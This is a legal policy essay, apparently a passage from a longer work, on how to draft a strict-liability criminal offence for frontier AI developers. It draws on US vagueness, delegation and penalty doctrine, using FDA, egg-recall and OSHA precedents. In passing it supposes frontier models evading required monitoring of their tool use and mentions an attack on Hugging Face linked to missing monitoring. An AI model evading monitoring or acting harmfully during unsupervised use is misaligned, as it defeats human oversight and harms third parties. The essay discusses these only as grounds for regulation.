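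Courts can uphold a loosely worded rule if prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew he was breaking it, because such a defendant can hardly complain that he had no warning. In *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that told drivers carrying explosives to avoid crowds and tunnels "so far as practicable". In a 1971 case, the Court recalled stressing in *Boyce* that the law punished only those who broke the rule knowingly. Without the word "knowingly", a driver who honestly believed the tunnel was the only practicable route would be guilty if a jury disagreed.

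Courts occasionally refuse to enforce even a clear law because the defendant had no notice of it. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Court reversed the conviction of a woman who had not obeyed a Los Angeles rule that people with felony convictions must register with the police. Nothing about living in a city would have alerted her to the duty. Low and Wood (2020) treat the decision as nearly a vagueness case, partly because the rule raised similar worries about arbitrary enforcement. OpenAI could not make Lambert's argument about a law aimed at a handful of frontier developers. A hobbyist who altered a downloaded model might succeed with it, which is another reason to leave hobbyists out of the offence.

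Businesses get less protection against vague laws than ordinary people do. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982), an Illinois village required shops to get a licence before selling anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule against a shop that sold pipes and roach clips (holders for cannabis cigarettes). The Court reasoned that businesses have to plan ahead, so they can fairly be expected to read the law first and ask officials if they are unsure. The village had a procedure for such questions, but the shop sued without using it.

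The Court also considered what words meant within the trade. Shops that sold roach clips knew what the term meant, even if a judge might have to look it up. An AI statute could likewise safely use a term such as "red-teaming" (attacking a model to find its faults), because developers know what it means, but "adequate safeguards" would be riskier because developers have no settled understanding of it.

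Under *Hoffman Estates*, courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws and in laws that require mens rea, and less in laws that restrict speech. Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, calls these categories "blunt", and they conflict when applied to a strict-liability AI offence. The offence regulates business, which favours the government, but it is also criminal, needs no mens rea and might restrict the publication of model weights, so a drafter should plan for the stricter test. Nor should a drafter assume the offence will survive because it clearly covers some conduct. The shop in *Hoffman Estates* lost partly because the rule clearly covered some of its goods, but in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Court rejected the idea that one clear application saves a vague law.

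### A moving standard for drug factories

The nearest precedent is in drug manufacturing. In 1962 Congress declared a drug adulterated if its maker did not follow "current good manufacturing practice", even if nothing was wrong with the drug itself. Shipping such a drug is the same strict-liability misdemeanour as shipping contaminated food. Because the law says "current", the standard can rise as the industry improves, without a new Act.

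In *United States v. Bel-Mar Laboratories, Inc.* (1968), a drug company and Morris Schechter faced 14 counts of shipping adulterated and misbranded injectable drugs. They argued that no manufacturer could tell what the phrase "current good manufacturing practice" required. Judge Mishler, of the federal trial court in Brooklyn, refused to dismiss the charges. The FDA had been inspecting factories and holding conferences since the late 1940s, and it had used the phrase for the methods of the more progressive firms, so the trade knew the term. After 1962 the agency also published regulations that set minimum requirements. Mishler thought the pace of change was a reason to uphold the law's general wording, because Congress could not write exact instructions for thousands of products whose makers kept changing their methods.

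He did find fault with the charges, which repeated the words of the statute without explaining what the defendants had done wrong in making the drugs. He ordered the government to specify how the defendants had fallen short, since they could hardly prepare a defence without knowing. Such an order helps a defendant at trial, but it comes too late to help a company decide whether to release a product.

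The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the same phrase in *United States v. Article of Drug* (1973). The manufacturer had not kept basic production records or properly tested its ingredients. It didn't deny that it had broken the FDA's regulations, or that they had given it adequate notice. The court adopted Mishler's reasoning and added that "current" means current when the company made the drug, so the government cannot prosecute a manufacturer for ignoring a precaution that nobody yet recognised.

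Neither decision upheld a conviction. The Mishler court ruled before trial, 11 years before Colautti, and relied on Boyce without mentioning that the law in that case punished only knowing violations. The Seventh Circuit was deciding whether the government could condemn a shipment. A court today might therefore be less willing to uphold an offence based on "current practice" alone.

A changing standard would also be harder to apply to AI developers than to drug makers, who had had about 20 years of inspections and conferences by 1968. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count only five to ten American firms developing frontier AI. With so few firms, the largest one's most recent practices might count as "current practice" for the whole industry.

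Published regulations made the drug rule fair in practice, and a drafter can still copy that approach. The statute could require current safeguards but specify that a person commits the crime only if they breach a specific published rule in force on the day of deployment.

### May Congress let an agency define the crime?

Published rules solve the notice problem, but having an agency write them raises a separate objection. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may not hand it to anyone else. Congress may let an agency fill in the details if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle". The U.S. Supreme Court said in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) that the statute must make clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority.

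*United States v. Grimaud* (1911) involved an offence very close to the one considered here. Congress had let the Secretary of Agriculture make rules for the national forest reserves and had set a penalty of up to a year in jail and a $500 fine for breaking them. Shepherds who had grazed sheep in a California reserve without a permit argued that the Secretary had in effect written a criminal law. The Supreme Court disagreed because Congress itself had made the breach a crime and fixed the punishment.

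Challenges of this kind seldom succeed. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* counts only two federal statutes that the Court has struck down on this ground, both in 1935. One of those rulings, *Schechter Poultry v. United States*, is an awkward precedent for AI. Brooklyn poultry dealers had been convicted of a misdemeanour for breaching a "code of fair competition" that trade groups had drafted and the president had approved. Congress had given the president almost no guidance on what such a code should contain, and the Court unanimously overturned the convictions.

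The Supreme Court has never settled whether Congress must give an agency more guidance when breaking the agency's rules is a crime. Two defendants convicted of making a temporarily banned designer drug raised the question in *Touby v. United States* (1991). The Court left it open because the statute behind the ban would have passed even a stricter test. The statute let the attorney general impose a temporary ban only to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. He had to consider the pattern of abuse and the risk to public health and publish 30 days' notice, and the ban lapsed after a year unless he extended it for six months.

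For a time the doctrine looked as if it might change. *Gundy v. United States* (2019) concerned a law that let the attorney general decide how to apply a registration duty to people convicted of sex offences before the law passed. Breaching that duty could lead to up to ten years in prison. The government won, but according to the *Harvard Law Review* comment, four justices signalled support for reviving stricter limits on delegation.

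The revival has not happened. In 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a system under which telephone companies pay into a fund for affordable service. Congress had set no maximum rate, but it had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect what was "sufficient", and the majority read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. Chief Justice Roberts, who had dissented in Gundy, joined the majority.

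That case was about money, so it doesn't answer the question in Touby. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, highlights Justice Kavanaugh's view that acceptable discretion shrinks as the agency's power grows. Because the power to define crimes is a large one, Congress should write an AI statute that would pass a stricter test, as the drug law did in Touby.

The Act should give the agency more guidance than an instruction to "make rules for safe AI". It should name the harms that the rules must reduce and limit the rules to particular subjects, such as testing, monitoring, containment and incident reports. It should also require the agency to consider how well a safeguard works and whether developers can realistically adopt it. The Act itself should set the compute threshold and the penalty.

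### Standards written by private bodies

Agencies often save time by adopting standards that engineers in the industry have already written. For AI, those standards could come from the Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. If Congress made it a crime to depart from the latest edition of a code written by the Forum, the members could add a safeguard that they already used and a rival did not. The rival would then be committing a crime, even though no official had decided that the safeguard was necessary.

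In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry. Four years later it approved a scheme in which producers only recommended prices and a government body decided. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court applied the same distinction to a private company that estimates how much the telephone fund needs. The FCC has final authority because it approves the company's budget, reviews its figures and has 14 days to change the resulting rate.

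Audits would raise the issue too, because deploying a model would be a crime if an assessor refused to approve it. But an assessor who applies an official rule to one model has much less power than a body that writes rules for everyone. A right of appeal to the Commerce Department would also help keep the final decision with the government.

Federal agencies can already incorporate private standards into regulations safely, because later editions have no legal force until the agency adopts them. If breaking the standard is a crime, the agency should also make the text free to read. Some standards bodies charge for copies, and it would be hard to defend convicting someone of breaking a rule they had to pay to read.

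State constitutions can be stricter than the federal one. In *State v. Crawford* (1919), the Kansas Supreme Court refused to enforce a law that required electrical wiring to follow the National Electrical Code, because the legislature had not enacted the code's contents itself. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled similarly in *Protz* (2017) on a workers' compensation law that required doctors to use the "most recent" edition of an American Medical Association guide. Texas courts weigh several factors, including whether the law lets a private body define crimes. A state that copied the federal offence should therefore name a dated edition in its own statute or have a state agency adopt one. California's S.B. 53 avoids the problem by requiring large developers only to describe how they take account of industry standards.

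### How would a court read an unclear term?

Even a specific, published rule will leave some questions unanswered. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several about training compute, which looks like the most exact term in these laws. Developers often use one model to generate training data for the next, and the law may not specify whether the compute used to generate that data counts. Training runs also fail and restart from an earlier point, and it may be unclear whether a developer has to count the repeated work.

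Suppose a developer uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations to train a model and another 0.2 × 10^26 to generate the training material. Deploying the model without an audit is a crime only if the second figure counts, because the first figure alone is below the threshold and the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above it.

Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The Supreme Court usually applies the rule only when serious doubt remains after the justices have studied the law's text, structure and history. Some justices would apply it sooner. Under either approach, the developer in this example has a good argument if Congress wrote "operations used to train the model" without defining the phrase further.

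The Commerce Department might announce that generated material counts. For 40 years, courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The change is smaller for crimes than for civil regulation, because the Supreme Court had already ruled in *Abramski v. United States* (2014) that interpreting criminal laws is a job for courts, not for the government. But it still means that agency guidance cannot safely fill a gap in the definition of a frontier model.

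Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term. The statute could direct the Commerce Department to specify by regulation how developers count operations, and a court would then ask whether the regulation stayed within that power. Judges may still read the power narrowly. According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, Justice Kagan cited *Loper Bright* when she read the FCC's authority as quite limited. Congress can reduce that risk by describing exactly what the department may define.

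An unclear definition would cause problems for civil enforcement too. When a statutory term is used in both civil and criminal enforcement, courts generally give it the same meaning in each, so a developer that won a narrow reading of "frontier model" in a criminal trial could rely on that reading to avoid civil duties.

### The 2025 order against regulatory crimes

Federal policy has turned against strict criminal liability. President Trump's *Executive Order 14294*, signed on 9 May 2025, calls strict-liability offences "generally disfavored" and tells agencies to consider civil enforcement instead. Under the order, prosecutors should focus on people who knew that their conduct was unlawful.

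The order covers federal regulations that carry criminal penalties. New ones should state the mental element for each part of the offence, and any that impose strict liability must go to a White House office for review. Agencies had a year to publish a list of their existing regulatory crimes, and the order strongly discourages prosecution for any offence missing from the list.

A presidential order cannot limit what Congress enacts. If Congress put every element of the crime in the statute, the order would have little to apply to. But the order would cover an offence that depended on Commerce Department rules, unless the department could use the exemption for rules related to national security. A president who disliked the offence could also tell prosecutors not to bring cases.

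The order protects frontier developers less than its tone suggests. It lists four factors for agencies to consider before they refer a case to prosecutors: the risk of harm, the defendant's potential gain, any specialised knowledge or licence, and evidence that the defendant knew about the rule. All four would weigh towards prosecuting a laboratory that released an unaudited model for profit. The order's stated purpose is to protect ordinary Americans from rules they have no reason to know about, and one of its objections to complex regulation is that it favours large corporations with expensive lawyers, which would be the defendants here.

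Agencies began by writing guidance, such as the referral policies that the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued in mid-2025, which largely repeated the four factors. Lawyers disagreed about how much would change. Latham & Watkins (2025) thought the practical effect might be limited. Beveridge & Diamond's *What the New Executive Order on “Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations” Means* predicted fewer but more severe environmental prosecutions, centred on deliberate misconduct. If the second forecast is right, prosecutors would probably leave honest mistakes under an AI offence to civil enforcement.

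### Two drafts of the same rule

A statute could make it a crime to operate a frontier model without "adequate safeguards consistent with best practice". The advantage of this wording is that it doesn't go out of date. If researchers discover a new danger, a developer may have to respond the next day, without waiting for an agency to act.

The developer would also have to guess what the law required. "Adequate" has the same fault as "sufficient reason" in Colautti, because it might mean adequate in the developer's judgement or in the judgement of experts chosen later. "Best practice" is also unclear, because it might mean what the most careful laboratory does or what most laboratories do. Suppose one laboratory monitors every internal test and four others monitor a sample. If the most careful laboratory sets the standard, the other four are committing an offence, and they may have started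 doing so only because a competitor improved its monitoring without telling anyone. If the standard is what most laboratories do, the whole industry can stay within the law even if every laboratory improves slowly.

With no mental element, this draft would probably be void for vagueness. A court might save it by confining it to precautions that every expert regards as essential, but the offence would then cover very little. The draft also has a delegation problem, because no agency writes the rule and juries and competitors would decide what the crime is.

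A second draft might read:

> A developer must not allow a frontier model to use tools on a computer network unless the monitoring described in Rule 4, as published on 1 March 2027, is operating. A change to Rule 4 takes effect 90 days after publication. A developer may ask the Department whether its monitoring complies, and the Department must answer in writing within 30 days. A developer that follows the answer commits no offence.

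This draft is much safer. A developer can read Rule 4 before it starts a test and can check its own logs to see whether the monitoring was on. A public body writes the rule, within limits that Congress can set in the same Act. There will still be disputes about wording, but the developer can settle most of them by asking.

The drawback is that the rules change slowly. Suppose researchers show on 1 June 2027 that models can evade the monitoring required by Rule 4. The department proposes a stronger version on 1 August, takes comments for two months and publishes the final text on 1 December. With 90 days' notice, the change takes effect on 29 February 2028, almost nine months after the discovery. Until then, a developer that knows its monitoring can be evaded can keep using it without committing an offence.

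Nine months is optimistic. The FDA proposed an overhaul of its drug manufacturing rules early in 1976 and did not publish the final version, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, until September 1978. AI changes faster than drug manufacturing did. The compute threshold in California's S.B. 1047 was already missing capable models before the bill could have taken effect. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, released in the same month that the governor vetoed the bill, could outperform many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

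Fixed rules are also easier to evade. Mowshowitz argues that any list of technical requirements would be easy to game, and that a list strict enough to stop a determined laboratory would burden everyone else. Under the 2024 model bill, officials would instead have scored each permit application as a whole, partly on the applicant's reputation, and updated the criteria at least once a year. Mowshowitz disliked that too, because a developer could follow every rule and still not know whether it would get a permit. For a criminal lawyer, though, discretion is less troubling in a permit decision than in the definition of a crime, because a developer without a permit knows that it doesn't have one.

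Congress can shorten the delay without giving up fair notice. The temporary power in Touby is a good model. Under a similar power, the department could issue an urgent rule on 30 days' notice, and the rule would expire after a year unless the department had completed the ordinary process. Congress could also keep "adequate safeguards consistent with best practice" as a civil duty, since courts accept looser wording when no one faces jail. The developer in the example would then risk a civil penalty from the day it learned that its monitoring didn't work.

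Advance rulings have worked in criminal law before, though not on a large scale. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which prohibits bribing foreign officials, a company can describe a planned deal to the Justice Department, which must issue an opinion within 30 days. A favourable opinion creates a presumption that the deal is lawful. Companies have seldom used the procedure, partly because they don't like describing doubtful plans to prosecutors. An AI developer might be just as reluctant to describe an unreleased model. It would be more willing to ask for a ruling if the Commerce Department handled the request, kept technical details confidential and could not use the request as evidence of guilt.

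The ruling would have to bind the Justice Department as well, or a developer could follow one department's advice and face prosecution by another. It should cover only the facts the developer disclosed, and it should lapse when the rule changes. The department issuing the ruling would need engineers who could answer within 30 days. If it missed the deadline, the developer should be free to go ahead at its own risk, because the published rule would still set out what the law required.

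## How severe can the punishment be without proof of fault?

Federal courts have accepted jail terms of up to a year for crimes that do not require mens rea, but it is unclear whether a judge could jail an executive who had taken reasonable care. The maximum fine for a company convicted of a Class A misdemeanour is ordinarily $200,000, but an alternative maximum based on the company's gain could reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

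### Why light penalties go with strict liability

In December 1948 a fruit seller named Morissette went hunting on an Air Force bombing range in Michigan. He took three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings, which he thought the Air Force had abandoned, and sold them for $84. The trial judge would not let the jury consider that belief, and the jury convicted him of stealing government property.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Morissette v. United States* (1952) because theft has always required a guilty mind. Justice Jackson gave several reasons for treating theft differently from public welfare offences, for which courts had dropped this requirement. In public welfare cases, the accused can usually prevent the violation with reasonable care, the "penalties commonly are relatively small", and a conviction does little damage to the offender's reputation. He also cited a 1918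 New York case in which Judge Cardozo upheld a moderate fine on an employer for an unintended breach of labour law, but left open whether the state could have imprisoned the employer.

Penalty size mattered again in *Staples v. United States* (1994). The defendant was charged with possessing an unregistered rifle that could fire automatically, a crime carrying up to ten years in prison, but he said he hadn't known it could. The U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew. Early public welfare offences, by contrast, typically carried at most a fine or a few months in jail, such as three months for selling unwholesome meat in England. The Court suggested that a felony might be "simply incompatible" with the theory behind these offences unless Congress clearly dispensed with mens rea, but it did not decide the point.

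In both cases the justices were interpreting Congress's intent. They did not say that the Constitution forbids severe punishment without fault, and in Staples they noted that Congress could expressly remove the mental element. If an AI statute expressly imposed strict liability, a defendant would have to argue that the punishment itself was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court has given little guidance on that argument, so most of the law comes from lower courts.

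### Three months in prison for contaminated eggs

Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Salmonella began to appear in tests of the hens and barns in 2006, and appeared more often over the next four years. The company tested its eggs only once in that time, in April 2009, after an outbreak at a restaurant it supplied, and found no salmonella. Until July 2010, the law did not require the company to test its eggs after a positive result from the barns.

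Federal health officials estimated that contaminated eggs made about 56,000 Americans ill in 2010. FDA inspectors found live and dead rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters of one building. Investigators learned that employees had falsified safety records and bribed an inspector. The company pleaded guilty to two felonies and a misdemeanour. The DeCosters pleaded guilty, as responsible corporate officers, to the strict-liability misdemeanour of shipping adulterated food. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated, and prosecutors agreed there was no evidence that anyone at the company had known. The trial judge fined each man $100,000 and sentenced each to three months in prison.

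The DeCosters appealed, arguing that the Constitution's due process guarantee forbids imprisoning someone who did nothing wrong personally. Earlier rulings gave this argument some support. A federal appeals court in Atlanta had ruled in 1999 that a state could not imprison a person merely for standing in a "responsible relation" to someone else's crime. The highest courts of Georgia, Minnesota and Pennsylvania had reached similar conclusions about business owners whose employees sold alcohol illegally.

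The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the sentences by two votes to one. Judge Murphy (2016), in *United States v. DeCoster*, reasoned that the two men were being punished for their own failures, not for their employees' crimes. Jack had decided which barns to test, and Peter had coordinated much of the work against salmonella and rodents. The trial judge had found that they knew or should have known about the risks. Murphy added that three months was short, and that the full Eighth Circuit had ruled in 1975 that even a one-year maximum was "relatively small". A misdemeanour conviction would not make them felons, and she saw no evidence that they faced any civil sanction as well. She also thought the prison terms were proportionate to an outbreak on that scale.

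Judge Gruender agreed with the result but not with all of this reasoning. In his view, the Park case allows a court to convict an officer for a subordinate's violation only if the officer was negligent. He agreed with Murphy's answer on due process only to the extent that it relied on the DeCosters' negligence. Judge Beam, dissenting, would have set the prison terms aside. He pointed out that Dotterweich and Park had paid fines and served no time, and he thought the government's concessions showed that the DeCosters had no guilty mind.

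The decision supports jail without fault less strongly than its outcome suggests. Two of the three judges thought that imprisoning an officer purely for a subordinate's violation would raise serious constitutional concerns, and the defendants' barns were in terrible condition. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the question open.

A judge could use the reasoning in DeCoster to jail an AI company executive who approves a launch without asking whether the evaluator's report has arrived, because checking is her job. An executive who approves a launch after his staff show him a forged report is also guilty under strict liability, and Park's defence of powerlessness may not help him, since he had the power to stop the launch. But jailing him might well be unconstitutional, and most people would think it unjust.

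Congress could avoid the problem by keeping strict liability for the conviction and the fine but allowing jail only if the officer was also negligent. Prosecutors would then have to prove negligence only in the few cases where they wanted a jail sentence. It is at least easier to judge whether an officer read a report than whether a model was safe.

### A cap of six months or a year?

The Sixth Amendment guarantees a jury in criminal trials, but courts don't apply it to petty offences. In *Blanton v. City of North Las Vegas* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a crime with a maximum prison term of six months or less is presumed petty. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the other penalties are so severe that the legislature must have regarded the crime as serious, but this is difficult. The drink-drivers in *Blanton* also faced a $1,000 fine and a 90-day loss of their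 licences, which the Court did not consider enough. It reached the same conclusion in *United States v. Nachtigal* (1993) about drink-driving in a national park, for which a judge could impose a $5,000 fine or up to five years of probation.

With a six-month cap, a judge could normally try an AI executive without a jury. The trial would be quicker and cheaper, and the judge could be a magistrate, who lacks the life tenure of other federal judges. The low maximum would also be closest to the penalties in the early public welfare cases, so it would be easier to defend against a challenge to jailing people without proof of fault.

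If the maximum sentence were one year, the executive would be entitled to a jury. Jurors can refuse to convict someone they think blameless, which is valuable when conviction doesn't require proof of fault. A jury would also give some protection to an unpopular chief executive whom the government wanted to punish for other reasons.

A six-month cap per offence does not limit the total sentence if prosecutors bring several charges. In *Lewis v. United States*, Justice O'Connor (1996) held that a defendant tried for several petty offences together has no right to a jury trial, even when the combined maximum exceeds six months. An officer charged over four unaudited versions of a model could therefore face two years in jail without a jury trial.

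Companies can't go to jail, so their right to a jury depends on the size of the fine. The Supreme Court has held that a $10,000 fine on a trade union was too small to require a jury, but that a $52 million fine clearly required one. If the offence carried at most six months in jail and a large corporate fine, a jury might decide the company's guilt while the judge decided its officer's on the same evidence, and they could disagree.

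Congress doesn't have to accept these combinations, because it can grant a jury trial by statute where the Constitution does not require one. It could set the maximum at six months, guarantee a jury trial, and limit the total jail term for charges tried together. Raising the maximum to the one year allowed for a Class A misdemeanour would add little protection for the public, but a jury would make a no-fault conviction easier to accept.

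### The ordinary limits on fines

Fines for most federal crimes depend on the class of the offence. Section 3571 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code sets these limits for each offence:

| Type of offence | Maximum for an individual | Maximum for an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Felony | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Misdemeanour resulting in death | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Class A misdemeanour | $100,000 | $200,000 |
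| Class B or C misdemeanour | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Infraction | $5,000 | $10,000 |

The limits override smaller amounts in older laws, so the DeCosters each paid $100,000 under a statute whose own maximum is $1,000. They also raised the maximum fine for a company whose wilful safety violation kills a worker from $10,000 to $500,000, although the maximum jail term stayed at six months (Washington Legal Foundation, 2016).

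A drafter can set a larger fine than the table's by naming it in the AI statute, but a smaller fine applies only if the statute also specifically exempts the offence from section 3571.

If anyone makes money from an offence, or someone other than the defendant loses money because of it, the court may instead impose a fine of up to twice the gross gain or twice the gross loss, whichever is greater. The Justice Department's manual for tax prosecutors (2024) treats the fixed amounts as the limits unless this alternative limit applies.

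### A company that gains $300 million

Suppose a company releases a frontier model without the required audit, gains $300 million as a result, and is convicted of one Class A misdemeanour. Under the fixed limit, the judge can fine it at most $200,000. Under the alternative, the maximum is twice the gain, or $600 million. If the company has $5 billion in annual revenue, these maximum fines equal 0.004% and 12% of a year's revenue.

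Prosecutors would first have to show how much of the money came from the offence, which is releasing the model without an audit. Releasing an audited model would be legal. Suppose the company launched on 1 March, and an evaluator would have approved the model by 1 April. If the $300 million came in evenly over a year, the company could argue that breaking the law had gained it only one extra month of sales, worth $25 million, and that the maximum fine was therefore $50 million. It could also argue that many customers would otherwise have paid for its older model. It might try to deduct the cost of running the new one too, since section 3571 does not define "gross gain". Each side would need economists to estimate what the company would have earned if it had waited for approval.

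A crime of unsafe internal use might involve no sales to count. The July attack on Hugging Face earned OpenAI no money, so prosecutors would have had to rely on Hugging Face's losses and show that the missing monitoring caused them.

A jury would have to settle these arguments. In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a jury must find, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact that raises the maximum fine. The case concerned a gas company whose subsidiary had stored mercury without a permit, which carried a fine of up to $50,000 for each day of the violation. The trial judge decided that the violation had lasted 762 days, which made the maximum $38.1 million, and fined the company $6 million. Justice Sotomayor's majority opinion gave the amount of a defendant's gain under section 3571 as an example of a fact that a jury must find.

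In the AI case, the jury could convict the company in an afternoon by comparing the launch date with the date of the evaluator's report. It might then spend weeks working out the company's gain from its accounts. Prosecutors could shorten this second stage by claiming only a part of the gain that nobody could seriously dispute, such as the first month's extra profit, but the maximum fine would fall accordingly.

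Section 3571 also lets a judge refuse to consider the alternative fine if it would "unduly complicate or prolong" sentencing. A judge did this in the case against PG&E, a Californian utility whose gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno in 2010, killing eight people. He rejected a fine based on the victims' losses as too complicated to prove, as the law firm Bracewell recounts in *U.S. Drops $562 Million Alternative Fines Act Allegation Against PG&E*. Prosecutors also sought a fine of up to $562 million, twice the $281 million they estimated the company had gained by ignoring safety rules, according to Courthouse News. The judge planned a separate hearing for the jury to decide the gain, but prosecutors dropped the claim while the jury was still deliberating on guilt.

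Robert Weisberg, a criminal law professor at Stanford, thought prosecutors might have feared that jurors would resent a longer trial and see the larger fine as excessive, since state regulators had already fined PG&E $1.6 billion. KQED reported that the jury found the company guilty and the judge imposed the maximum fine he could, $3 million. Prosecutors had evidence of deliberate violations and still could not get the larger fine.

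The alternative fine has worked better in negotiated cases, because a company that pleads guilty can admit the gain so that prosecutors don't have to prove it. The Supreme Court listed fines of $400 million on LG Display for price-fixing and $448.5 million on Siemens for foreign bribery offences. Companies have paid large fines even for strict-liability misdemeanours. In 2009 Eli Lilly pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour under the food and drug statute for promoting its drug Zyprexa for unapproved uses, and paid a criminal fine of $515 million. Because Lilly agreed to pay, no court had to decide whether it could impose such a fine on a company that was not at fault.

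### Is $600 million too much for an honest mistake?

A fine of $600 million is hard to reconcile with Jackson's explanation that public welfare offences carry small penalties. The Eighth Amendment also forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government confiscate $357,144 from a man who had tried to take it out of the country without reporting it. The money was lawful, and the majority thought forfeiting all of it was grossly disproportionate to a failure to report. An AI company that missed an audit would make a similar argument, especially if its model had harmed nobody.

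The government could reasonably defend half of the amount. A company that earns $300 million by breaking the law, even by accident, has no strong claim to keep it, and losing the money would only put the company back where it started. The second $300 million is punishment, and punishment on that scale needs proof of fault. Congress could therefore limit the fine for the base offence to the amount gained and allow double the gain only if prosecutors prove that the company acted knowingly.

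That would be fairer, but prosecutors would still have to prove the gain. A fine linked to the company's total revenue would be easier to calculate, because the jury could take the figure from audited accounts. The EU's AI Act uses this method for developers of general-purpose models, with a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $5 billion in revenue, 3% would be $150 million. But the European Commission can impose those fines only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so they are not a precedent for large fines without fault.

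The simplest choice is for the AI statute to set a fixed maximum fine, well above the ordinary $200,000 limit but small for a company that spends billions on AI. A judge could then impose the fine based on the conviction alone. A maximum of $20 million for each version, for example, would be 100 times the ordinary limit but only 0.4% of $5 billion in revenue. Congress would need to expressly exclude the alternative fine, or prosecutors could still seek $600 million.

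Fines for officers also need a separate limit. Section 3571 allows the alternative fine when "any person" gains from the offence, and it applies to individuals as well as organisations. Read literally, it could expose an executive to a fine of twice the company's gain. A judge would have to consider the executive's income and resources before setting the amount, but a statute that punishes honest mistakes should rule out such a fine.

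### Supervision, withdrawal and disqualification

A judge can already put a convicted company on probation, for up to five years for a misdemeanour. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2006 Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2006) automatically require the company not to commit another crime during the probation. The judge may add other conditions reasonably related to the offence, as a later copy of the same guideline on VictimLaw (2018) confirms. Without any new law, a judge might require an AI company to set up a compliance programme, report every planned launch and let an outside expert inspect its records.

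Supervision may affect a company's decisions more than a fine, but it has limits. The judge in the pipeline case put PG&E on probation for five years under an independent monitor, and during that time the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire its equipment had started. Probation did let a second judge question the company in public and order it to trim trees near its power lines. But the threat behind such orders can be weak, because a judge who revokes probation can resentence the company only within the original maximum. A company facing a $200,000 limit could decide it has little to lose by disobeying. Congress should therefore set a separate penalty for breaking the conditions of probation.

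A judge's power to order a company to withdraw a model is less certain. Leaving the model on sale would breach the ban on further crimes if every day of unaudited use were a new offence, but not if the statute counted one offence per version. A judge might be able to order withdrawal as a condition related to the offence, but the company would appeal, and a drafter should not rely on it. The statute should expressly authorise the court to order a company to stop offering or using a model until it has a satisfactory report.

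An order to withdraw the model after conviction might come too late to matter. The Eighth Circuit upheld the DeCosters' sentences almost six years after the egg recall, and most frontier models are obsolete in far less time. Such an order is useful mainly against a developer that has kept its weights private and refuses to give up a profitable model.

Judges already have a limited power to disqualify company officers. U.S. Courts' *Chapter 3*, a guide to probation conditions, explains that a judge can bar an individual from an occupation directly related to the offence, or restrict how they practise it. The power does not cover organisations. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2005 Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2005) also require a reason to believe that the person would otherwise commit similar offences, and limit the ban to the minimum needed to protect the public. Under that test, a judge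 could seldom ban an executive for one honest mistake. A ban that outlasted probation, or that followed automatically from conviction, would need new legislation.

Long bans would also weaken the legal case for strict liability. Murphy upheld the DeCosters' sentences partly because she saw no further civil sanctions, and a ban could hurt an executive more than three months in jail would. In 2007, three executives of the company that sold the painkiller OxyContin pleaded guilty to a strict-liability misdemeanour. None went to prison, but the health department barred them from federal health programmes for 12 years, which largely shut them out of their industry. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), a federal appeals court agreed that the department had the power to bar them, but ruled that it had not justified such a long ban.

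A narrower order would fit an AI offence better. The court could suspend an officer's authority to approve launches and internal tests for a year or two but let him keep his job. Someone else would then make those decisions, and a missing report would not end the officer's career. Congress could require prosecutors to prove at least negligence to obtain a longer ban.

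## What does the US workplace-death offence show about weak penalties?

A low maximum penalty makes a strict-liability offence easier to uphold in court, but prosecutors may not bother with a crime that carries only a few months in jail. US workplace safety law is the best place to look for evidence. Since 1970, an employer whose wilful breach of a safety standard kills a worker has faced at most six months in jail for a first offence, and federal prosecutors have brought only about two cases a year.

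### What prosecutors must prove

The offence is part of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Section 666(e) of Title 29 of the U.S. Code, *Civil and criminal penalties* (2024), sets a maximum penalty of six months in jail and a $10,000 fine. After an earlier conviction, the maximum doubles to one year and $20,000, so even a repeat offence is only a misdemeanour. Under the same section, knowingly making a false statement in a safety record has the same maximum penalty as a first offence of causing a death.

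An archived manual for federal prosecutors, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Willful Violation Of A Safety Standard Which Causes Death To An Employee*, lists four elements:

- the defendant is an employer whose business affects commerce;
- the employer broke a safety standard, rule, order or regulation made under the Act;
- the violation was wilful;
- the violation caused an employee's death.

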